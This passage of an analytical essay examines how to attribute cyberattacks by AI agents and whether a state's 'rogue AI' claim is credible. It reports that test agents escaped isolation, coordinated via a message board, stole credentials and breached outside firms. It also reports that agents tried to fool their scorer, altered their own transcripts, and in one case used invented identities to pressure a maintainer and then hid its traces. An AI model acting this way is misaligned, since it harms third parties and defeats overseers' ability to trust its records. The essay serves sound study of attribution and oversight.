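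Lin's middle level of attribution was the person at the keyboard. When an AI agent takes that person's place, investigators have to work out which model it was, who operated it, and what the operator told it to do. In the cases of 2025 and 2026, victims could often tell that an AI was at work, but answering those three questions depended mostly on records held by whoever ran the model.

### What Hugging Face could find out alone

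Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. Over a weekend in July 2026, intruders used a malicious dataset to get into its servers, stole credentials and spread through several internal systems. The company announced the break-in on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system".

The pattern of activity supported that conclusion. Hugging Face had logged more than 17,000 events, and the attackers had worked through many short-lived computing environments. Their software seemed to build on a tool for AI security research. When Hugging Face asked commercial AI models to help analyse the log, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own machines, and finished the analysis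 in hours instead of the usual days.

Hugging Face could not tell which model the attackers had used. It suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without restrictions. The models belonged to a commercial developer that had switched off some of their safeguards for a test. Hugging Face had left out this explanation, which is the mistake Fenton and Neil warn about.

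The network traces were also misleading. Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. The programmer Simon Willison quotes its finding that the agents ran the whole campaign from a code-testing service on another company's computers (Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*). The agents had also logged in with the credentials of real Hugging Face users, which they had found exposed on the internet. Turla also hijacked other people's infrastructure, but there is no sign that the agents did it to shift blame. They needed a route to the internet and used what they found. An investigator who stopped at the server or the accounts would still have blamed an innocent customer.

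One trace, the name of an internal OpenAI server found in Hugging Face's investigation, did point to the right company. OpenAI later disclosed this but does not say when Hugging Face noticed the name or how it interpreted it. The name alone would have been weak evidence, because OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer and anyone who knew the name could have planted it.

On 20 July no one had yet publicly attributed the breach at Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach*. Hugging Face had already gone to the police. The Decoder, a news site about AI, reports that the company contacted the FBI before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible.

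### How OpenAI discovered its own agents

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether the intruders had reached any of OpenAI's data.

Two days later, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity on an internal server. Staff traced it to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can break into software. According to OpenAI's later technical report, nothing at that point suggested a link to Hugging Face. On 20 July, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account on an outside service. When they asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, it replied that it had already cancelled two of them because its own attacker had taken them.

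Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls the credential match his favourite detail of the affair. The match alone did not establish a common source, because some of the credentials the agents collected had been publicly visible and a second thief could have taken the same ones. OpenAI says only that the match made a common incident possible. When the two companies compared further notes, they found that Hugging Face had independently come across the same outside storage account and the OpenAI server name. All three matches together are unlikely to be a coincidence.

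Matonis had linked the Olympic hackers to earlier attacks in much the same way, but he had to work from public records. OpenAI and Hugging Face could compare their private records, and they had the answer within a day.

OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, which it called "an unprecedented cyber incident" (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*). Hugging Face accepted the explanation. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote that the company believed there had been "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part (Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*).

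OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. On 27 June, an alert led its staff to agents in the same test that were passing each other messages through an internal server and using it to reach other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the server had crashed, responders discovered that agents had taken control of it and shut it down. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. When Hugging Face described an attack by unknown AI agents nine days later, OpenAI apparently did not connect it with its own agents' recent hacking of its systems.

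On 17 July, OpenAI could have denied in good faith that it had attacked Hugging Face. The operator of an AI agent can therefore issue a sincere but false denial, which is rarely possible when a government's own officers carry out the attack.

### What only OpenAI's records could show

Hugging Face could tell from its logs what the agents did on its servers, but not what they had been asked to do. Any claim that an AI went rogue depends mainly on those instructions.

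OpenAI had the agents' instructions, transcripts of their actions, and their chains of thought (the text a model writes as it works through a problem). Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later examined part of this material. They found that all or nearly all of the attacking agents had started with ExploitGym tasks (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Each agent was told to break into a particular program using one specified flaw, and warned that any other approach would fail. The instructions did not call for an attack on Hugging Face.

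The attack came from many agents in separate test runs, although from outside it had looked like the work of a single attacker. About 95 percent of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages on an internal server, and around 700 of those joined the attack. One agent gave hundreds of assignments to others. In their recorded reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task and unethical, then joined because it would help the group.

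The records also contain evidence of the agents' motive, but accounts of it differ. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding the test answers online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that most of them were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many agents already had a way to produce the right answer, but expected the scorer to reject it if they had not earned it properly. Hugging Face would have had difficulty guessing either motive, because from its side the agents appeared to be stealing data and credentials as a spy or criminal would.

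The best statistical evidence that the test itself drove the attack is that agents on the message board mostly discussed tasks that may have been impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym (22 percent), but these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents stuck on them looked for another way to pass. A person who wanted Hugging Face's data would have had no obvious reason to rely mainly on those agents.

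OpenAI also traced the behaviour to training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing it. The agent found a way to copy the hidden original and got full marks. Such rewards make a model more likely to repeat the behaviour. OpenAI found that such unauthorised probing became more frequent during one of the training runs behind the research model.

The evidence that nobody ordered the attack is detailed and coherent, but almost all of it comes from the company whose agents carried out the attack.

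### What outsiders checked

OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike, among others, to validate its key findings. CrowdStrike's job was to assist the outside lawyers of OpenAI, the company under suspicion, so it was not an independent investigator.

Two other companies hold evidence that OpenAI did not control. Hugging Face's logs confirm that the attack took place and roughly how it unfolded. Willison notes that JFrog, which makes the server software that the agents had exploited inside OpenAI, published fixes for eight security flaws and credited OpenAI staff with reporting them. That supports OpenAI's account of how the agents reached the internet, but it does not show who first used the flaws or why.

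Wijk and colleagues carried out the most extensive investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices and working with about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the message board. To test whether the collection of transcripts was complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. If OpenAI had held back the transcripts of a large group of agents with different orders, many of the sampled messages should have had no known author. The check is a good one, although OpenAI supplied both the transcripts and the message board entries.

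The investigation was narrow. OpenAI set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with the investigators on seven questions to examine about the agents' behaviour. The investigators did not examine how that behaviour had arisen in training, how far the break-in had spread, or how OpenAI had conducted its own inquiry. They could not run the research model that had done most of the hacking, because OpenAI had closed off access to it. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and it cut some context about how it had trained and used that model. They did not see OpenAI's technical report before it came out, and confirming its claims was not part of their job. They took no payment, though OpenAI covered about $400,000 of computing.

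They could therefore check what the agents had been told and what the agents then did. Nobody asked them to find out whether anyone at OpenAI had wanted the attack to happen, and transcripts would probably not show that.

Some agents had also tampered with the evidence by making a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. In one transcript, an agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded result is "SPOOFTEST". Wijk and colleagues found altered records of this kind in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of the total. All were small, obvious trials, but subtler ones would have been harder to find. OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two findings may concern different records. Still, anyone who relies on an AI's logs to show that it acted alone must consider that the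 AI may have edited them.

In their reasoning, the agents nearly always gave the scorer as their reason for tampering. In a shorter summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. One of the most serious exceptions was an agent that submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a misleading description. Since a false flag is meant to deceive human investigators, the rarity of that motive makes one by the agents themselves unlikely.

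The volume of text also weakened the investigation. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (short pieces of text), so the investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

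### Agents that invented people

The Hugging Face agents mostly ignored human investigators. A few weeks later, agents in a British government test tried to deceive real people without being told to.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed data leaving one of its systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff had run a hacking exercise 122 times using seven models, with internet access enabled and the developers' cyber safeguards turned off. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

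In the most serious case, an agent using Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

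In this case, the agent invented personas, disguised its traffic and altered traces while trying to solve a puzzle. Before 2026, an investigator who found such evidence could reasonably infer that a person had something to hide. AISI cannot say how far the agent understood that the people were real. Other agents found and used the accounts that one agent had left behind, so an outside analyst who grouped the activity by account would have mistaken several agents for one culprit.

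AISI knew the source at once because the traffic was leaving its own computers, and it stopped the tests within an hour. Because AISI is a government body, it was in effect admitting that a state's agents had attacked foreign or private parties without orders. In statements to ABC News, Anthropic and OpenAI did not dispute AISI's findings (*AI models used fake identities to trick humans in cyberattack*, 2026).

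Some victims do not know they have been hacked. ABC News also reports that Anthropic had disclosed three cases in which its models hacked into outside organisations during tests, and that none of the targets had noticed. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government heard about it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". If Australian investigators had found the traces during those roughly three months, without an explanation from OpenAI, they would have had to consider a foreign spy service.

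### Attacks that people directed

In other recent cases, AI agents did much of the hacking under human direction. Anthropic described the best-known case in November 2025, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. A group had used Anthropic's model Claude against about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the work, while the human operators chose the targets and stepped in at a handful of important decisions. They got Claude to help by pretending to work for a security firm testing its clients' defences.

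Anthropic could see this because the hackers had used its service, where it could read their requests and examine their accounts. But it did not publish the technical traces that would let others check the link to China. China's Foreign Ministry said it was not familiar with the report and that China opposes hacking. The ministry did not blame the AI, which would have been hard to do because Anthropic's report was based on what the human operators had asked for.

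Investigators knew much less about an intrusion in Taiwan in early July 2026. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) summarises the findings of the Israeli security firm Dream. Up to eight AI agents worked for four days, mapped 21 government systems, took over at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. They then targeted the nuclear safety agency and several energy companies. Dream could not determine which model the agents used. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that AI agents had attacked government agencies, but did not name a source.

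Lee, of the Institute for Security and Technology, thinks such gaps will become common. American developers publish reports on hackers who misuse their models, and he argues that Chinese developers do not. Open-weight models make the problem worse because hackers can run them on private machines, where no developer keeps a log. TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm, found that Chinese state-linked groups had more than doubled their attacks after they started using DeepSeek and other open models.

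Whoever set up the Taiwan attack told the model, falsely, that it was carrying out an authorised security test. The hackers who used Claude told a similar lie. The Hugging Face attack involved no such lie, because OpenAI really was testing its agents. A false cover story in the instructions is good evidence that a person meant to do something the model would otherwise refuse, but an investigator can use it only after getting hold of the instructions.

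People also directed the attacks by Russian-speaking hackers that Google described in its November 2026 report. The hackers' shared language narrows down who they might be, but Russian speakers live in many countries, and some work for criminal gangs.

Older tracing methods still work when people build the tools. In August 2026, the US Justice Department seized the web domains of a scanning and relay system that hackers had used since 2018. Lee reports that investigators linked it to a Chinese company, Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology, whose clients included the Chinese army and China's Ministry of State Security. Contractors leave business records, while an AI agent run for a few days may leave very few.

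### From the model to the order

| Case | How the source came to light | What is known about the orders |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude, 2025 | Anthropic examined accounts on its own service | People chose the targets |
| Taiwan, July 2026 | No model or operator publicly identified | Somebody told the model the attack was authorised |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI and Hugging Face compared private records | The agents had orders to do something else |
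| AISI's tests, July 2026 | AISI's monitoring caught its own traffic | AISI set a puzzle but did not rule out using the internet or deceiving people |

The Taiwan and Hugging Face attacks took place within days of each other and looked much alike to their victims. In both, several agents moved quickly through a network, took over accounts and copied data, and investigators could not identify the model. However, people had directed one attack, while nobody had ordered the other. An attack's speed and number of steps can indicate that an AI was involved, but they do not show which of these two attacks people directed.

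Firmly identifying the model would still not identify the operator, because a popular model has many users. If Dream had matched the Taiwan agents to a Chinese open-weight model, the match would not have proved that Chinese hackers were using it. Hugging Face, an American company, was using such a model for its defence that same month. A closely guarded tool such as Turla's Snake was much stronger evidence of who was using it.

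Identifying the operator also does not show whether it ordered the attack. OpenAI was running the agents that attacked Hugging Face, just as Arland was running the agent that broke into Belmark's ministry in the invented example. The operator's instructions distinguish a rogue AI from an ordinary attack, but they can be hard to interpret. An operator can order an attack outright, or set a goal and leave the methods open. AISI had not told its agents to stay off the live internet or to avoid deceiving people, because it had not thought that necessary. It did not order the deception, but its omission made it easier. An operator who wanted the agents to deceive people might have written the same prompt as a careless one.

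Once the agents at OpenAI reached the message board, they also gave each other assignments, and Wijk and colleagues think the agents may have treated these as instructions. An investigator who recovered only one of those agents would have found it following orders and might have assumed that a person had given them.

### How China and Russia received OpenAI's account

Chinese and Russian media largely repeated OpenAI's explanation. According to the American newsletter ChinaTalk, a 29 August report in *Science and Technology Daily*, which China's science ministry publishes, drew heavily on the two investigations and on Western coverage. The report included OpenAI's description of the incident as a warning about what powerful agents can do without adequate safeguards. The Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网) had already covered OpenAI's timeline in an article headlined *关于 Hugging Face 入侵事件，OpenAI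 终于放出了时间线* ("On the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI has finally released a timeline").

A state-owned Russian site that translates foreign news published Bloomberg's account of OpenAI's presentation at the Black Hat security conference (ИноСМИ's *Тревожный звоночек* (2026)). The headline, in translation, was "Alarm bell: artificial intelligence teamed up against people". The article repeated OpenAI's explanation that the agents had been trying to cheat on a test and did not suggest that they were working for the American government.

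No Chinese or Russian official appears to have called OpenAI's account a cover story. This is weak evidence that either government believed it, because a little-noticed official remark would be easy to miss and neither government had much reason to dispute the account. The attacker and the victim were both American companies, so neither government had to decide whether to retaliate. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) highlights a part of the story that flattered China, in which an American model went out of control and a Chinese one helped with the defence.

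Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a publicity stunt to show how powerful the developers' new tools were.

Beijing had been much less trusting when it saw itself as the target. In March 2026, a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry about reports that the Pentagon was talking with leading companies about AI tools that would search China's power grids and other sensitive networks for weaknesses. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, called the United States "the leading source of instability in cyberspace" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks*, 2026). If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese power company that July, Chinese officials would have heard OpenAI's explanation with those reports in mind.

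## Does the record of false flags make a "rogue AI" claim less believable?

An official in Beijing who distrusted OpenAI's explanation could have defended that distrust with a short argument.

1. States have disguised their attacks as the work of others.
2. A rogue AI is a convenient culprit, because nobody can punish it.
3. The state that blames a rogue AI holds most of the evidence.
4. It could forge that evidence.
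5. Its claim therefore deserves little weight.

The argument is inferred from points that different people have made separately, and nobody seems to have published it in this form. Hendrix (2026), in *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*, reports that after OpenAI's announcement, many observers thought the company was shifting blame from its executives and engineers to its AI. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), which proposes verifiable identities for AI agents, lists owners who disown their agents' actions among the threats the proposal has to handle. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, warn governments not to hand autonomous hacking agents to proxy groups for the sake of plausible deniability.

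Giving the claim "little weight" could mean that Belmark should remain as suspicious of Arland as it was before, or that it should become more suspicious. The argument supports at most the first conclusion, because past lies by states do not show that guilty states blame rogue AIs more readily than innocent ones do.

### Past disguises pointed away from their authors

Some states have lied about cyberattacks by blaming others. Sandworm's forged header pointed to North Korea, and the false fronts that Russia and Iran invented pointed to activists and criminals. A state that blames a rogue AI, however, admits that the attack came from its own systems and that it had lost control of them. No state is known to have made this admission falsely, although capable AI agents are so new that there has been little time for one to do so.

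A state looking for cover also has simpler options, such as denial. After Anthropic reported in 2025 that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude, a spokesman for China's embassy in Washington replied that such attacks are hard to trace and that the Americans were using the issue to "smear and slander" China, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre.

Alternatively, a guilty state could say that someone had hijacked its servers, as Turla did to the Iranians, and so avoid confessing that its AI was out of control. Legal experts have given that excuse some support. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) quotes the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a guide to how international law applies in cyberspace, according to which an attack's origin in government infrastructure is "usually insufficient evidence" for attributing it to that government.

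These options lose much of their value once the evidence is strong. Suppose Belmark has published detailed logs of Arland's attack and an ally has confirmed them. A flat denial would convince few people, and it would be too late to plant Corvian code. Blaming an AI may be Arland's best remaining option, and it takes no preparation before the attack.

A state's "rogue AI" claim is more believable if the state comes forward before anyone suspects it, because a guilty state would rarely give up the chance of never being caught. OpenAI came forward before anyone had publicly blamed it, but it already had less chance of going undetected because Hugging Face's evidence included the name of an OpenAI server.

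### What the admission costs

Belmark cannot sanction an AI agent or put it on trial, but it can penalise whoever was running it. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compares such an operator to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked. He says the owner did not want the tiger to hurt anyone but is still responsible for the lock (Tucker, 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*).

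A government might find it even harder to avoid responsibility. Under the international rules on state responsibility, the conduct of a state's organs counts as the state's own. If Arland's intelligence agency was running the agent, Belmark could argue that Arland is responsible even if nobody ordered the attack. It is unclear whether a court would apply this rule to something an AI did without orders.

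The admission is also embarrassing. When asked whether OpenAI had turned the breach into marketing, Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations told Hendrix that "no lab would want this incident". A government would presumably want such an incident even less, because other countries would ask what else it could not control.

But a state that has been caught must weigh these drawbacks against being blamed for a deliberate attack. The players in RAND's exercises would have treated a Chinese attack as an act of war, but they saw China as a necessary partner when the attacker was a rogue AI. If a false claim could get a state treated as a partner instead of an enemy, the claim would be worth considerable embarrassment.

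The legal consequences may be small too. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) examines eleven incidents that it classes as autonomous attacks by states. Technical attribution was fairly strong, but legal consequences and compensation were "close to absent". Companies have faced little more than that so far. Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive wanted companies held accountable for such mistakes but was not taking legal action at the time.

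A rogue-AI claim could also protect individual officials. Tucker reports that some legal experts think criminal investigations of the recent AI attacks would face an extremely high burden, because the AIs acted autonomously and there is no evidence that anyone designed them to hack other networks. If Russia had convincingly blamed an AI for the Olympic attack, prosecutors would have struggled to show that any of the six indicted GRU officers intended it.

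The damage a state does to itself by admitting a loss of control is therefore better evidence of honesty in some cases than in others. After a minor break-in, a state suspected of ordinary spying might face only a diplomatic protest, so it would gain little by inventing a runaway AI. A guilty state would gain much more from that lie after an attack that could start a war, so the claim is easiest to doubt in the cases where wrongly rejecting it would be most dangerous.

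### Who holds the evidence, and could a state forge it?

*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* treats whose system carried out an attack, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment as separate questions, and warns that proof of one does not establish another. Belmark's logs might show whose system it was, but any orders would be in Arland's records.

People already distrust accounts they cannot check, even when nobody is blaming a rogue AI. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reports that experts questioned how autonomous the 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude was. Dan Tentler, cofounder of the security company Phobos Group, wanted to see logs, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. After the Hugging Face breach, the FBI declined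 to comment while others called for "more transparency", according to Combs (2026) in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*.

But the claimant does not hold all the evidence. Hugging Face had its own logs. A government would also have spies, who might have been listening to the officials who would have given the order. Arland could not edit that evidence and might not know it existed.

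The evidence that a state could forge an AI agent's records is indirect. Some of OpenAI's agents altered their own transcripts, though only in small and obvious ways. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* lists threats that include running an altered model and impersonating a registered agent with its own credentials. The idea that a state could use such methods to fool foreign investigators is an inference, and no published experiment seems to have tested whether complete training and operating records can be forged.

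It would be easier for Arland to leave evidence out of its records than to forge it. If an official gave an order in person, the written records would be genuine but misleading, because the order would be missing from them. A large forgery would have to match the victim's logs and whatever internet and cloud companies had recorded. AI could help Arland write a million plausible entries, but Arland would not have seen the logs they had to match.

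Even if forgery is possible, that alone does not show that Arland forged anything, just as the existence of the CIA's Marble tool did not show that the CIA had framed anyone.

### How much a claim should change a government's mind

Suppose Belmark has traced a break-in to one of Arland's AI agents, and Arland says the agent went rogue. Before hearing the claim, Belmark thought there was a 20 percent chance that Arland had ordered the attack. If Arland would blame a rogue AI whether the attack was deliberate or accidental, the claim has a likelihood ratio of 1, and Belmark's suspicion should stay at 20 percent.

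Belmark then asks Arland to open its records to outside investigators. Suppose 60 percent of honest claimants would agree, but only 10 percent of lying ones would.

| Arland's response | Honest claims | Lying claims | Chance that Arland is lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the claim | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| Opens its records | 48 | 2 | 4% |
| Refuses | 32 | 18 | 36% |

If Arland agrees, suspicion falls to 4 percent before investigators have read any of the records, and whatever they find there is further evidence. If Arland refuses, suspicion rises to 36 percent, but the claim is still more likely to be true than false. An honest state may refuse because the records would reveal whom it spies on and which software flaws its hackers use. Cisco Talos made a similar point about accusers in 2018, suggesting that organisations with secret sources on an attack may be the least willing to share what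 they know.

Access is stronger evidence of honesty when fewer lying states would grant it. If lying states learned to prepare convincing records and 40 percent of them granted access, it would lower suspicion only to 14 percent. If they granted access as often as honest states did, it would not lower suspicion at all.

The same calculation can account for the objection that guilty states have better options than blaming an AI. If half of them denied everything instead, only 10 guilty states would blame an AI for every 80 innocent ones that did. Arland's claim alone would then reduce suspicion from 20 to 11 percent. But innocent states may be too embarrassed to admit an accident. If half of them stayed silent while every guilty state blamed an AI, the claim would raise suspicion to 33 percent.

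Nobody knows which effect is larger, but some evidence suggests that operators keep quiet about real accidents. The Australian government learned that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare portal about three months after it happened.

A less direct example comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), in which AI models played rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Eighteen of the games had at least one accidental escalation. Each model privately learned of its own accidents and was prompted to consider telling its opponent, but none ever explicitly said that an escalation was unintended. The models also interpreted their opponents' accidents as deliberate aggression. Human leaders may behave differently, but a government that relied on such models for advice in a crisis might be told that an accident was deliberate.

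Belmark should account for the record of false flags in its starting estimate, which was 20 percent. If Arland has often disguised attacks before, Belmark might reasonably start at 60 percent. Access would then lower suspicion to 20 percent, and refusal would raise it to 77 percent. Belmark should not discount the claim again for Arland's past lies, since the starting estimate already includes them.

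The record of real AI accidents should also affect the starting figure. Before July 2026, an official might have considered an AI attack that nobody ordered far-fetched. Since then, OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AISI have each admitted to at least one. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* describes that summer's incidents as evidence of an "ongoing lack of effective safeguards".

Those accidents all happened during tests, so they are an imperfect guide to how often a spy agency's AI agents would go wrong. Dubber and Lazar argue that competition pushes states to deploy autonomous hacking agents before fully testing them, which would make accidents more likely. In June 2025, however, they found no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous one.

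### Rivals that already distrust each other

The United States and China would probably not start at 20 percent. In August 2026, a day after the US Justice Department announced that it had seized domains used by hackers it linked to the Chinese state, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said the accusation "lacks evidence". He added that the United States was widely condemned as the world's largest "hacking empire" (Feng (2026), in *China rejects US cyber smear*).

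Three weeks later, Martin (2026) reported in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had cited Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China. If his ministry had later found one of them in a Chinese power grid, it would probably not have assumed that this was an accident.

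Americans might also doubt a claim that a Chinese AI had gone rogue. Stella Biderman, who runs the AI research nonprofit EleutherAI, said that if a Chinese model had attacked Hugging Face, people would have considered it "an act of cyberwarfare". NonZero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem* builds on that remark with a scenario in which a non-state group uses an AI agent to shut down part of the American power grid, hawks in Washington blame China on weak evidence, and the president retaliates.

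Shashank Joshi, *The Economist*'s Washington bureau chief, replied that the United States would probably not blame China for such an attack, and that even if it did, retaliation tends to stay limited. An unnamed AI policy expert said officials would not "jump to a conclusion" if they couldn't tell whether China or a rogue AI was responsible. NonZero answered that both assumed a president who listens to competent analysts.

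The surveys partly support Joshi, since doubt about the culprit made people less willing to back retaliation. But RAND's players favoured more aggressive measures when they could not tell whether further attacks were coming, and a government facing a blackout would not know that either.

*The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) proposes a way for the two countries to warn each other quickly about AI accidents. One model is a 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other about accidents with nuclear weapons. A hotline could deliver a rogue-AI claim within minutes, but by itself it would not make the claim more believable. Such claims might become more believable over time if both sides used the hotline to report small accidents that the other could later confirm. Ruhl concedes that China has ignored such hotlines before, including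 during the 2023 spy balloon crisis.

### When the choice is not just accident or lie

So far the AI has either acted alone or followed an order that Arland is hiding. Three other explanations are harder to detect.

Arland might release an AI and then disown it. Suppose Arland tells an agent to learn everything it can about Belmark's energy policy, removes the agent's restrictions and stops supervising it. If the agent then disables a power station, Arland can truthfully say that nobody ordered the attack, and it can open its records, which contain no such order. Dubber and Lazar expect that a rogue agent could come from a deliberate deployment gone wrong as well as from an escape during development. A great power might take that risk because, according to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), AI-equipped proxies make intervening in other countries' conflicts cheaper and easier to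 deny.

Investigators would then need to find out what Arland expected. They could look for earlier tests in which the agent behaved this way, identify who removed its restrictions, and check how quickly Arland tried to stop it. Arland could fake innocence by not putting its warnings in writing and by staging a late attempt to shut the agent down. Belmark might never learn whether Arland was reckless or wanted the attack, but it could still hold Arland responsible, just as Nelson would hold the tiger's owner responsible.

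An AI might also plant evidence that implicates a state without being told to. An agent that wanted to avoid being shut down could leave traces of the Corvian hacking group in Belmark's network. No public case of this exists, but in AISI's tests an agent invented human identities to get malicious code approved. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, thinks AI may become good at false flags, for example by imitating known groups' scripts, although motives, money trails and servers would still provide clues.

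Corvia would be innocent but could not clear itself by opening its records, because it never ran the agent. If Belmark discovered that the Corvian traces were planted, it would suspect a hostile state of planting them, as investigators did after the Olympics. It would now also have to consider that an AI might have planted them on its own. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that a rogue AI could be "a novel class of threat actor", whereas defence planners have traditionally thought about human ones.

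The operator's transcripts would be the best evidence because they could show the agent choosing the disguise. But a guilty operator could order the agent to frame Corvia, delete the order and present the disguise as the agent's own idea. If the agent had copied itself to computers in many countries, as Dubber and Lazar fear, there might be no complete transcript.

Finally, a third state could make a rival's AI appear to have gone rogue. Corvia secretly takes control of Arland's agent and sends it into Belmark's network. Arland searches its own files, finds no order and sincerely announces that its AI went rogue, when in fact Corvia ordered the attack. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) includes third-party attacks blamed on the wrong country among the risks that could destabilise a crisis between the United States and China.

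Belmark would need to know who had been logging in to Arland's agent. Network traffic provided this kind of evidence when it revealed that Turla was using the Pakistani hackers' servers. Arland would have a strong reason to help, since proof of a break-in would be a better defence than saying its AI was out of control. But a guilty Arland could stage a break-in to its own systems for the same reason, so records from a telecoms company in another country would be more convincing than Arland's logs.

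### Telling an accident from a design

| Evidence | What would suggest an accident | How a state could fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Training and operating records | Orders to do something else, and earlier signs of the same behaviour | Edit or withhold records, supply a different model, or give deliberately vague orders |
| Damage to the claimant | The agent harmed its own operator before attacking anyone else | Invent the damage or sacrifice something cheap |
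| The attack's aims | Targets that helped with the agent's task but were useless to the state | Add pointless targets to a useful attack |
| Access to the agent | No sign that an outsider controlled it | Erase the traces of outside control |

Investigators could test the records by giving the same model the same instructions in a sealed copy of the original environment. If it attacked again in several runs, Arland's account would become more believable. The outside investigators at OpenAI could not run this test on the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. A state could cheat by training a model to misbehave on cue, or by supplying one that had nothing to do with the attack. If an outside company had stored copies of the records before the attack, both kinds of cheating would be harder.

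Damage to the claimant is the most convincing evidence that an AI went rogue when it was serious and happened early. For example, OpenAI's agents shut down one of the company's own servers days before Hugging Face announced its break-in. But a claimant that suffered damage could still have ordered the attack. Deliberate attacks such as NotPetya have spread further than their makers seem to have expected, so a state can accidentally harm itself with its own weapon.

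The attack's aims would reveal less about whether a spy agency's agent had acted without orders than they did for OpenAI's agents. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face for help with a test, and once investigators knew about the test, the break-in made little sense as espionage. An agent trained to spy on Belmark would probably keep spying on Belmark after it stopped following orders, and what it stole would still be useful to Arland.

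Belmark could, however, watch what Arland did with the stolen files. If Arland's negotiators seemed to know Belmark's position in the next round of energy talks, Arland had at least chosen to benefit from the attack. If Arland was guilty, it could avoid giving itself away only by not using the files, which would mean giving up much of what it wanted from the attack.
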